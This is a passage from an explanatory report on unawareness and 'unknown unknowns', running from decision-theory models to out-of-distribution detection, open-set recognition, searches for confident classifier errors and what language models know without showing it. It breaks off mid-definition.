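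Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that a standard model uses the same states as both the theorist's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If each of the theorist's states specifies whether there is a lawsuit, so does each of the agent's, and the agent can hardly have overlooked the question. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding subjective states, which describe the world as the agent sees it and in which a statement may be neither true nor false.

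### Models with room for a missing possibility

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replaced the single set of states with a lattice of state spaces, ordered by how much each can express. Suppose an investor is thinking of buying a firm that may face a lawsuit and may be about to produce a valuable innovation. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of these possibilities. The two spaces below it have two states each, and one covers only the lawsuit while the other covers only the innovation. The bottom space has a single state that mentions neither. A projection links each state to one in a poorer space by erasing what the poorer space cannot express.

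Together the spaces contain nine states. The lawsuit happens in three of them, two in the richest space and one in the lawsuit space. It fails to happen in another three, and the question doesn't arise in the remaining three. An investor who has never thought of the lawsuit has beliefs about a space that omits it. The opposite of an event no longer includes all the other states, because it excludes those where the question doesn't arise. Knowing that one of a space's states is the true one also requires that space's vocabulary. Necessitation therefore fails in its original form, so the proof no longer works.

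A lattice also distinguishes being unaware of an event from assigning it a probability of zero. In Schipper's example, three contracts for buying the firm differ only in a clause about the lawsuit.

| | Buyer's payoff if there is a lawsuit | Payoff if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Contract 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3 | 100 | 80 |

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 and prefers both to contract 3. A buyer who is certain of a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 and prefers both to contract 1. A buyer who has missed the clause is indifferent among all three. No probability of a lawsuit can explain this indifference, because a lawsuit and its absence cannot both have probability zero, so the probability is undefined for this buyer.

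Schipper concedes that the test may alter what it measures, because a buyer who compares the contracts closely enough to choose between them may notice the clause, and her preferences may then change.

What should she believe once she has noticed? Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this. In their theory a state specifies the consequence of every available act. A patient choosing between drugs A and B, each of which either cures her or has no effect, has 2 × 2 = 4 states to consider. She then learns that the drugs can cause a rash, which had never occurred to her. With three possible consequences there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. According to the rule, probability moves to the new states in such a way that the old ones keep their ratios to one another. If she gives the five new states a total of 0.20, each old probability shrinks by a fifth:

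| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs cure | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Only A cures, B has no effect | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Only B cures, A has no effect | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Neither has any effect | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Five states with a rash from at least one drug | Not on the list | 0.20 |

"Both cure" is four times as likely as "neither has any effect" both before and after she adds the five new states. If she later learns that neither drug will give her a rash, ordinary Bayesian updating removes those states, divides the remaining probabilities by 0.80 and restores her original probabilities. This is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism.

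The example assumes the 0.20, because the theory does not determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine anyone's starting probabilities either. That is fair, but someone who has just been surprised still needs the number and has to get it elsewhere, such as from statistical estimates of how often unseen types turn up. The fixed ratios also suit only discoveries that do no more than add to the list. If the patient learns of the rash because the manufacturer has withdrawn drug B, she has reason to doubt B's cures as well, and the ratio of 0.30 to 0.20 should change. A defender of the theory can treat this as two steps, first adding the states and then updating on the withdrawal.

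Karni and Vierø apply the same rule to a state that is already on the list but has a probability of zero. In Newtonian mechanics, light from a moving torch should travel faster than light from a stationary one. A physicist who trusted Newton could describe the alternative, that both travel at the same speed, but took it to be impossible. Conditioning can't correct this false conviction, because rescaling zero always gives zero. Their theory covers both kinds of unknown unknown and distinguishes between them, which the four-cell table does not do.

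### Does the theorem rule out standard models?

In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2015), Fritz and Lederman accept the proof but deny that it justifies the title of the 1998 paper. They object that Dekel and colleagues impose the three axioms in every state of a model. Some states are in a model only to represent what the agent considers possible, and the theorist does not claim that agents would behave there as described. The arguments for the axioms concern real situations, so they apply only to the states that represent such situations.

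Suppose, in the Watson example, that the theorist wants to describe only the silent night, c, and includes a and b just to express Watson's uncertainty. The possible states are the same as before, but in a and c Watson is now unaware of any event that includes a and leaves out b. In c he is therefore unaware of a human intruder. He does not know that there is one, does not know that he does not know, does not know that he is unaware, and is unaware of being unaware. All three axioms hold in c and necessitation holds everywhere, even though Watson is unaware of something in c.

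The axioms fail in state a, where Watson knows that there is a human intruder and is also unaware of the possibility. This would be absurd if a described a night with an intruder, but Fritz and Lederman respond that it does not, and that Dekel and colleagues also allow odd subjective states, in which even "p or not p" may fail to be true. They also argue that some such state is unavoidable. Plausibility and AU introspection imply that an unaware agent does not know that it does not know that it is unaware. To represent this, the model needs a state in which the agent knows that it is unaware, and KU introspection rules out any such state. It therefore makes little sense to impose KU introspection in every state when the other two axioms require an exception.

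This is a good reply to the theorem as stated, although it gives up some of the simplicity of standard models, since a reader can no longer take each state at face value. Another difficulty is harder to remove, and it arises because a standard model treats statements that are true in the same states as the same event. "The dog barked" is the same event as "the dog barked, and Holmes is either smoking or not smoking". Suppose that being aware of a conjunction means being aware of both halves, and that being aware of a statement's negation means being aware of the statement. Inspector Gregory, who is aware of the dog, must then be aware of a tautology, and so of the contradiction that negates it. But all contradictions are the same event, including "there is a black hole and there isn't", so he is aware of black holes too. The same reasoning makes him aware of everything, even if the theorist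 imposes these assumptions in only one real state.

Fritz and Lederman avoid the problem by distinguishing three meanings of "aware". An agent can be aware of something by attending to it, by having the concepts to conceive of it, or by being able to process a sentence about it. Gregory has the concepts to think about the silent dog, but he does not attend to it until Holmes mentions it. He could also have all the concepts in a very long logical formula and still be unable to process it. Fritz and Lederman reject the principle about conjunctions for attending and conceiving, but allow that it may hold for processing. Their position is consistent, but it depends on treating logically equivalent sentences as one event. That assumption fits language models poorly, because their answers can change with the wording.

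### Can a language model be unaware?

If an unaware agent is one for which some probability is undefined, language models seem unable to qualify. Their token probabilities come from a function called softmax, which converts a score z for each token in the vocabulary:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model computes each token's probability using an exponential, which is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability. So does every finite text, including one about an empty petrol tank or a disease that doctors will discover in 2060. Rounding can produce zeros, as can sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens.

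The fact that a language model gives every text a positive probability tells us very little about awareness. A machine that pressed the 27 keys of a simple typewriter at random would do the same, and nobody would credit it with having thought of the empty tank. The probability of a text also differs from a degree of belief in what the text describes. "The moon is made of cheese" may well be more probable than some true sentence about lunar basalt, because people write it more often. Savage's list contains ways the world might be, while the model assigns probabilities to texts, and it can do so without anyone having considered the possibilities those texts describe.

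The three meanings of "aware" (processing a possibility, conceiving of it and attending to it) are more useful. A model can process the possibility of an empty tank if it responds sensibly when the prompt mentions one. Conceiving is hard to rule out for any system that combines words freely. A model trained only on texts from the 1940s would not have the word "AIDS", but it could still describe an infection that destroys the body's defences. A model can most clearly be unaware in the sense of not attending, as when someone asks why the car will not start and the answer does not mention petrol.

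*A Computational Theory of Awareness and Decision Making* (Devanur and Fortnow, 2016) defines an agent's unawareness of an object as, roughly, the time the agent needs to generate that object in a given environment. For a language model, the environment could be the prompt and the time could be the number of answers sampled. If each answer has a probability q of mentioning the possibility, the first mention takes 1/q answers on average, and the chance of at least one mention in n answers is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.2, the empty tank first appears after five answers on average and has a 99% chance of appearing within twenty. With q = 0.001, the first mention takes a thousand answers on average, and the chance of one within twenty is only 2%. The random typewriter would need about 2 × 10²⁴ attempts to type "the tank is empty", so by this definition it is almost wholly unaware of that possibility,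 even though it excludes nothing.

Unawareness in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the prompt, since a question about the fuel system would lead the model to mention q. The evaluator therefore has to choose where to draw the line between aware and unaware. This kind of unawareness also fails to satisfy all the 1998 axioms. One of them, plausibility, implies that an agent is aware of everything it knows. Fritz and Lederman reject this when awareness means attention, because a person can know that there are more than four stars without having the question in mind. Likewise, a model can know about petrol but hardly ever mention it, and so count as unaware of it in this sense.

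A model can also warn that its list may be incomplete, since an agent can know that it has unknown unknowns without being able to name one. But if a model adds this warning to every list, whether or not the list is complete, the warning does not show that it can tell when something is missing.

Schipper sees no way to make a person systematically unaware of a possibility again once an experimenter has mentioned it. Language models without memory between conversations avoid this problem because they start each conversation from the same parameters. An evaluator can ask about the empty tank in one conversation to check that the model understands it, then estimate q from a thousand others in which nobody has mentioned petrol.

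## Interpolation, extrapolation and confident error

A neural network interpolates when a new input lies among its training examples and extrapolates when the input lies beyond them. On a popular account, the network answers correctly when it interpolates, and its unknown unknowns lie where it extrapolates. If that were right, an evaluator could find the dangerous questions by measuring how far each one is from the training data, without checking any answers.

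Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, describe half of this account as a commonly accepted adage: an algorithm performs worse once it passes from interpolation to extrapolation. The other half is about awareness rather than accuracy. If a model does become less accurate far from its training data, it meets known unknowns there when its confidence also drops, and unknown unknowns only when its confidence stays high. Distance from the training data could therefore help with only one of the two questions behind the table, whether the model knows the answer.

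### Inside and outside the training data

On a line, interpolation means working between known points. Someone who has measured the boiling point of water at sea level and at 2,000 metres interpolates when she estimates it for 1,000 metres and extrapolates when she estimates it for 5,000. When each example consists of many numbers, "between" needs a definition, and the usual one is the convex hull. With two numbers per example, one can picture the examples as pins in a board, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a point x is in the hull of the examples x₁, x₂, … if it is a weighted average of them:

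x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

(Researchers also say that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits all its training examples perfectly. That is a fact about the model's fit, not about where a new input lies.)

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in 784 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training examples. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every example in at least one direction, and each extra dimension adds more directions. A house's size, age and price can each be ordinary, yet the house can still lie outside the hull because no other house in the data combines so much space with so low a price.

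A theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 shows how fast the problem grows. Pick N points uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions, and then pick one more. As d increases, the probability that the new point is in the hull of the others tends to

- 1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d
- 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points. For d = 784 it is about 10¹¹⁵, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem describes the limit as d grows, so these figures are only a guide.

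Most lists of 784 brightness values look like static. Real images, such as handwritten digits, occupy a thin, curved region among them, unlike random points in a ball. Balestriero and colleagues argue that this doesn't make interpolation common, because how often it happens depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, however thin the data are within it. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but the hull of any finite set of points on it is a polygon inside the circle, so every new point on the circle is outside the hull.

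They then checked three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They reduced each image to either a patch from its centre or a shrunken copy of the whole, and counted how many test images were in the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more numbers per image. It was already negligible for the largest patches, whose 147 numbers made up only 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet one.

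One objection is that a network first converts an image into a list of features, called an embedding, and may interpolate among embeddings rather than raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues therefore repeated the count with embeddings from ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet. Each embedding has 512 numbers, of which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random.

| Share of test images in the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
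|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Using all 512 numbers could only lower these shares, because a point inside the hull stays inside it when some of the numbers are dropped.

On the convex-hull definition, nearly every new image is extrapolation, including the ones that networks classify correctly. A network that names almost every test digit is extrapolating on nearly all of them, so its knowledge can't be limited to where it interpolates. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation need not be avoided and that the field needs better geometrical definitions. The second conclusion is safer. A new handwritten 7 is outside the hull much as every person has a combination of measurements that nobody else has, so classifying it correctly doesn't show that a network can cope with anything most people would call new.

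### Distance in a learned representation

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks Balestriero and colleagues counted in the wrong space. The 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer may all depend on a few underlying quantities. Imagine two neurons that each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. As an object moves along the line, the pair of responses traces a curve. The middle positions are between the ends of the line, but their response pairs fall outside the straight segment that joins the curve's end points.

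To recover the underlying quantities, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then tries to reconstruct them. He fed the reconstructions back into the original classifier. With eight numbers, and sometimes only four, it was about as accurate as before, so the compression had kept the information needed to classify the images. In those few dimensions, nearly all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images were in the hull of the training images.

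The two results concern different spaces, so they do not directly contradict each other. Part of Bonnasse-Gahot's result also follows from having so few dimensions, since tens of thousands of points in four dimensions leave little room outside their hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that reducing data to fewer dimensions distorts its geometry. They took the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions, where every corner is outside the hull of the rest, and applied eight popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the drawings, many corners appeared to lie among the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this concern, because it shows that the classifier did not depend on the information lost in the reduction.

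His more useful finding is that being close to a training image mattered more for accuracy than being inside the hull. He compared the two with 16 numbers in the bottleneck, which put about half of the test images inside the hull and half outside. Both inside and outside, test images nearer to a training image were more likely to get the right label. The exception was one poorly performing type of network on CIFAR-10, for some measures of distance. The effect of the hull itself varied across networks and datasets. This is decent evidence for the accuracy half of the popular account, with "near" and "far" in place of "inside" and "outside". However, it comes from small networks and from test images that belong to the same collections as the training images.

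Distance in a learned representation can also miss inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. Training favors features that separate the training classes, so the network may discard the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar input from those classes. A digit classifier converts a photograph of a shoe into 128 numbers, as it does any other image. If those numbers resemble the ones for a 2, the network will label the shoe a 2 with high confidence. The distance measure will miss the error because it uses the same numbers, which place the shoe near the training data.

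### Density and foreign images

Another way to define familiarity is by probability density, which is high where training examples are common. An input in a low-density region is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data by that measure. This suggests training a generative model alongside the classifier to estimate the density of each input, and refusing to answer when the density is low. If this safeguard worked, the refusals would turn many unknown unknowns into known unknowns.

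Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it could fail badly. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it gave to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each colour value in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

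| Glow's training images | New images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Images from the other dataset received higher likelihoods in both cases. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so the gap of just over one bit per number comes to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a likelihood around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new picture of the kind it had trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other families of generative model. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods.

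Part of the explanation is that the most likely single outcome may not look like a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but anyone who saw it would doubt that it came from this coin. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap to the means and variances of the two image collections and the curvature of the model's density. Roughly, images that vary less can be closer to the peak of the density than the training images are.

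The coin example also points to a fix: reject inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this test to groups of images. The test can still fail. For a Glow model of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images overlapped so heavily with those of new faces that no threshold could separate the two. Two other kinds of model had less overlap on the same images, so whether an input looks foreign depends on the model as well as the data.

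Better models would not remove the difficulty. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that it persists even when the model's density is exactly right, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. Take a firm that ships cubic boxes with sides of up to one metre, and let the density of the side length x be 2x. A box with a 10 cm side has a density of 0.2 and a box with a 90 cm side has 1.8, so the small box looks like the anomaly. Now let the firm record volumes, v = x³, instead. The density of v is

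2x / (3x²) = 2 / (3x)

which is about 6.7 for the small box and 0.74 for the large one. The large box has become the anomaly, although nothing about the boxes has changed. A threshold on density therefore needs some outside reason for preferring one description over another, and the paper recommends building such prior knowledge into the method explicitly.

### New combinations of familiar parts

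A fourth definition is based on the parts of an input. If a model was trained on red squares and blue circles, a blue square is a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape. One could call this interpolation and reserve "extrapolation" for inputs with a new part, such as a green triangle.

This definition can contradict the convex hull test. If objects are described by ten yes/no features, each of the 1,024 possible objects is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube. Training data with 1,023 of them include every feature both present and absent, in hundreds of combinations, so the last object counts as interpolation when judged by its parts. It still counts as extrapolation under the convex hull test, because it lies outside the hull of the other corners.

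It is difficult to decide what counts as a part. If the parts are letters and punctuation marks, no English sentence is ever new, but if they are whole paragraphs, almost every text is. The evaluator has to choose a level in between, and the model may not divide the input in the same way. A model can also be wrong about an input whose parts are all familiar. In the research on classifiers described below, the standard example of a confident error is a white dog shown to a model that has seen black dogs and white cats.

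### Classes missing from the training data

Long before anyone applied the four categories to language models, two groups of researchers working on image and text classifiers borrowed Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknown" and gave it different meanings. In open-set recognition, it means a class of object that was absent from training. The field starts from the problem that an ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these", so one trained only on cats and dogs must label a raccoon as one or the other.

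*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. The paper focused on the support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form separates two classes with a flat boundary. It labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. Collecting more counterexamples gives only limited help because "each negative example is negative in its own way", a line the paper quotes from two earlier researchers.

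Their remedy is to penalise a classifier for claiming territory where it has no data. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space far from any training example, and let S be a large region that contains both O and the training examples. Then

open space risk = ∫ f(x) dx over O ÷ ∫ f(x) dx over S

Open space risk is the share of the "dog" region that has no support in the data. Suppose the training dogs have scores between 2 and 5 on a scale that runs to 100, and the classifier answers "dog" for every score above 1. The "dog" region then spans 99 units, of which 96 are open space, so the risk is 97%. The 1-vs-set machine, developed by Scheirer and colleagues, adds a second boundary parallel to the first and positions both by weighing open space risk against errors on the training data. If the second boundary cuts off everything above 6, the region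 shrinks to 5 units, of which 2 are open space, and the risk falls to 40%.

They also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

In one experiment, the system learned to recognise 12 people and was then tested on images of 94 people, 82 of whom were not in its training data. Openness was 1 − √(24/106), or 52%. The new method and an ordinary support vector machine did about equally well when the test contained only the 12 known people, but the ordinary machine fell well behind as unknown people were added.

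The object-recognition tests were harder. In one set of trials, each classifier was trained on 70 images of its target class and 14 images from each of five other classes, then tested on picking out the target among 87 other classes. The 1-vs-set machine beat ordinary support vector machines with the same kind of flat boundary in nearly every comparison. Scheirer and colleagues scored these tests by F-measure, which combines the share of targets that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because a classifier that misses 99 of 100 targets but correctly rejects 100,000 other images is still 99.9% accurate.

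Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, expanded this vocabulary to four types of class and credited Rumsfeld with the idea. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses the same four names differently.

| Type | Geng and colleagues | *A Unified Survey* |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Classes with labelled training examples | Training samples known to belong to the known classes |
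| Known unknown | Labelled counterexamples, such as backgrounds | Samples known to belong to none of the known classes |
| Unknown known | Classes with a description but no examples in training | Samples of known classes that turn up unlabelled in testing |
| Unknown unknown | Classes with neither examples nor a description | Samples of unknown classes that turn up in testing |

For Geng and colleagues, a zebra is an unknown known if the classifier was trained without examples of zebras but was given a description of them as striped horses. This does not resemble knowing something without knowing that one knows it. A class's type depends on what the builders supplied during training, so it stays the same whether the finished classifier mistakes a zebra for a horse, gives no answer or guesses correctly.

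Geng and colleagues distinguish open-set recognition from "classification with a reject option", in which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low but still assumes that every input belongs to one of its classes. An open-set system has to reject inputs that an ordinary classifier might label with great confidence. When it succeeds, it has detected that it can't identify the object, which makes the object a known unknown in this report's terms. The field still calls the class an unknown unknown. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024), for example, applies the phrase to everything outside the region that the known classes occupy.

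### Searches for confident errors

The other group of researchers used "unknown unknowns" to mean confident errors, which are a practical problem because of how companies check automatic decisions. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews a photograph only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, so confident errors get through without review.

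Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied confident errors in *Beat the Machine* (2011), using software that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Random checks find very few of the serious mistakes. Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and that the classifier is right 95% of the time on each type of page. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one with hate speech that the classifier had passed as harmless, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. Checking the pages where the classifier is least certain requires reading fewer pages but finds known unknowns.

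Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find pages that would fool the classifier. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added instant feedback on the classifier's verdict. Workers then concentrated on harmless pages that the classifier flagged, which were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version set separate tasks for the two kinds of mistake and paid up to 50 cents a page, with higher payments for errors the classifier had made more confidently. Trusted reviewers checked the submissions.

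| Pages that revealed an error | Beat the Machine | Sample spread evenly across confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | More than 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

About a quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence. The errors in the comparison sample were mostly pages that the classifier had almost classified correctly. These percentages show how quickly motivated amateurs could find mistakes in classifiers that did well on the usual tests. They don't estimate how often the classifiers failed in ordinary use, because the workers were paid for finding failures.

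Attenberg and colleagues also asked whether the errors had anything in common. They trained a new model only on the errors the workers had found, and it learned to tell the two kinds of mistake apart fairly well, which would be unlikely if those errors were isolated. It did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the errors the workers had found. The classifiers seemed to be wrong across whole areas that ordinary sampling had hardly touched.

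In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated the search for unknown unknowns caused by biased training data. For their image experiment, they deliberately built a training set in which every dog was black and no cat was. A classifier could separate the two animals perfectly by colour alone, ignoring noses and whiskers, and would then call a white dog a cat with high confidence.

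Their method needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, plus an "oracle", such as a human expert, who can give the true label of a limited number of images. It works in two steps:

1. It collects the test images that the classifier calls "cat" with confidence above 0.65, and sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
2. It treats each group as a slot machine with an unknown payout. It draws one image from every group and asks the oracle for the true label. From then on it favours groups that have produced many errors, with a bonus for groups it has sampled little. It also allows for the fact that each image it draws leaves fewer errors in the group to find.

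On the images, the search often checked a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, but rarely checked a group of white cats. It found errors more efficiently than random checks or checks of the least confident answers. It also did better than two methods that picked the images furthest from the training data, even though only those methods had access to the training set.

If confident errors simply lay furthest out, as the popular account holds, the distance methods should have been hard to beat in that last comparison. But the search had an advantage because it learned from each of the oracle's answers, while the distance methods chose all their images in advance. The result shows that crude distance was a poor guide in this experiment, but a better measure might still work. The 0.65 threshold is also low for calling an answer "confident", since even a perfectly calibrated classifier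 would be wrong on 35% of the answers it gave with exactly that confidence.

Later projects combined people and algorithms. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* derives simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident answers, and shows each rule to workers to start their search. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge whose organisers rewarded participants for finding photographs that leading models had misclassified in a large public collection.

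### Unfamiliar inputs and confident errors are different things

Some authors use "unknown unknowns" to mean both unfamiliar inputs and confident errors. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines them as instances of unseen classes or distributions for which a prediction is "generally overconfident and false". This definition assumes that models are generally overconfident on unseen classes, which needs to be tested by experiment. It also leaves no obvious name for an unseen class on which a model is appropriately uncertain.

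Confident errors occur on familiar classes. Hate speech was one of the two classes that the advertising software had learned, and dogs were one of the two in the image experiment. Both are known known classes by Geng and colleagues' definitions, so an open-set system that detected only new classes would not have flagged the pages or the white dogs.

Calling the white dogs unfamiliar because the training set contained none defends the popular account only by stretching "unfamiliar" to cover whatever the model gets wrong. Models make some confident errors on inputs that are familiar by any reasonable measure. A hastily written 7 can look almost identical to hundreds of 1s in the training set, and that similarity will make a classifier call it a 1 with high confidence. A model can also learn a common mistake from its training data, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and repeat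 it when asked a question that appeared very often in that data.

Models can also answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. If an input counts as unfamiliar when it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, nearly every new photograph that a model classifies correctly is an example. An open-set system trained without raccoons is also correct when it labels a raccoon "unknown". In arithmetic, there are about 8 × 10²³ ordered pairs of twelve-digit numbers, so almost none of these addition problems can have appeared in any body of text. A program that has learned the rule for addition will still solve them, however far they are from its training examples.

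The popular account holds only as a tendency. Other things being equal, a classifier is more likely to be wrong about an input that resembles nothing in its training data, and it may well be confident when it is wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues mention earlier work in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network read it as another digit with high confidence. An evaluator with a limited budget has good reason to include unusual inputs, but would be unwise to skip the usual ones or to count an unusual input as an unknown unknown before seeing the model's answer and its confidence.

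### Language models and undisclosed training data

All of these measures are difficult to apply to current language models. Open-set recognition assumes a fixed list of classes, and a model that answers in free text has none. Distance measures require access to the training set. Most companies that sell access to leading language models do not publish their training data, so an outsider cannot find the training example nearest to a question, let alone compute a hull or a density.

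Even with the text, it would be unclear what should count as near. Counting shared strings of words is simple, but it can understate or overstate how close two texts are. A riddle translated from English into Welsh shares almost no words with the original, yet a model that learned the English version may still recognise it. Changing a single digit in a well-known arithmetic problem leaves nearly all the words the same but changes the answer. An evaluator can instead compare meanings by using a second neural network to turn each text into an embedding, but the result then depends on which differences that network preserves, as it did for the shoe and the digit 2.

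The model's own probability for a question can serve as a built-in density when data is missing, but it does not reliably indicate how hard the question is. "Wat is teh captial of Frnace" is an improbable string but an easy question, and many people would give the wrong answer to the highly probable "What is the capital of Australia?" Because text consists of separate tokens, re-encoding them one for one does not change its probability. Probability does shrink as a text gets longer, however, so the evaluator has to correct for length before comparing two questions.

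In practice, evaluators can fall back on substitutes for distance, and each captures a different kind of novelty:

- **Questions about events after the training data end.** The facts are new, but the form of the question may be thoroughly familiar. The substitute also stops working if the model can search the web.
- **Questions that nobody has published.** The wording is new, but a fresh exam question about photosynthesis asks for facts that appear in thousands of textbooks.
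- **Invented people, places or rules.** The names are certain to be new if the evaluator checks them, although a made-up board game may still work much like a real one.

If a model fails on one of these sets and succeeds on another, the results don't show whether it extrapolates well in general, so the evaluator has to say what was new about the questions in each set.

The search for confident errors is easier to apply to language models, because Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method for classifiers whose training data they could not see. The groups could be questions on the same topic that the model answers with similar confidence, and the oracle could be an expert or a reliable reference work. The evaluator would still need a way to judge free-text answers, but would not need to know what was in the model's training data.

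## Unknown knowns in language models

An "unknown known" in a language model can mean at least four things. The model may give the right answer with low confidence, or abstain when it could have answered. It may answer correctly only under some prompts. Its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, may distinguish the right answer from wrong ones even though its output does not. Or it may state a fact when asked but fail to use it in reasoning. A model can fit some of these descriptions but not others for the same fact, so the claim that it "knows more than it shows" is unclear unless the reader knows which test was used.

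### One fact under four tests

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. The results below are for an invented model. The probe in the third row is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations.

| Meaning of "unknown known" | Test | Result | Unknown known? |
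|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with low confidence, or abstention | Ask the plain question | "The Stone Roses", at 92% confidence | No |
| Right answer under only some prompts | Put a paragraph about the band's early days, with its name removed, before the question | "Oasis" | Yes |
| Right answer in the activations but not in the output | Ask the plain question and let a probe score twenty bands | "Oasis" scores highest | Yes |
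| Fact the model cannot use in reasoning | Keep the paragraph and ask for the band's first album | "Definitely Maybe", which is right | No |

A test that used only the plain question would classify this fact as an unknown unknown. A second model might reply "Oasis, but I'm guessing" to every wording, which would reverse the results in the first two rows.

Only the low-confidence test measures second-order knowledge, while the others measure how easily a model can be prompted to produce the fact. A model with poor recall could still have good second-order knowledge. For example, it might answer only one in ten wordings of a question correctly, but accurately estimate its chance of being right at 10%.

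### Right answers that a model withholds

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of how often a model declines questions it could have answered. They fine-tuned (further trained) Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions, half of which it could already answer. In one version, they replaced the answers to the other half with "I don't know".

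| Training answers for unknown facts | Test questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Right answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The version that could abstain was much more accurate on the questions it answered, but its overall share of right answers was 6.7 percentage points lower. If all of those lost answers are among the 41.3% of questions it declined, it could have answered about one in six of the declined questions correctly. This estimate is loose because some of those answers would have been lucky guesses, and it depends on the training as much as on the model's knowledge.

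### Knowledge that depends on the prompt

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey, turn prompt-dependence into a formal definition. They treat a piece of knowledge as a set of questions q with their answers a, covering every way of asking for it. An evaluator can test only some of these. With ε as a probability threshold, knowledge is

- prompt-agnostic if P(a | q) > ε for every question the evaluator tests
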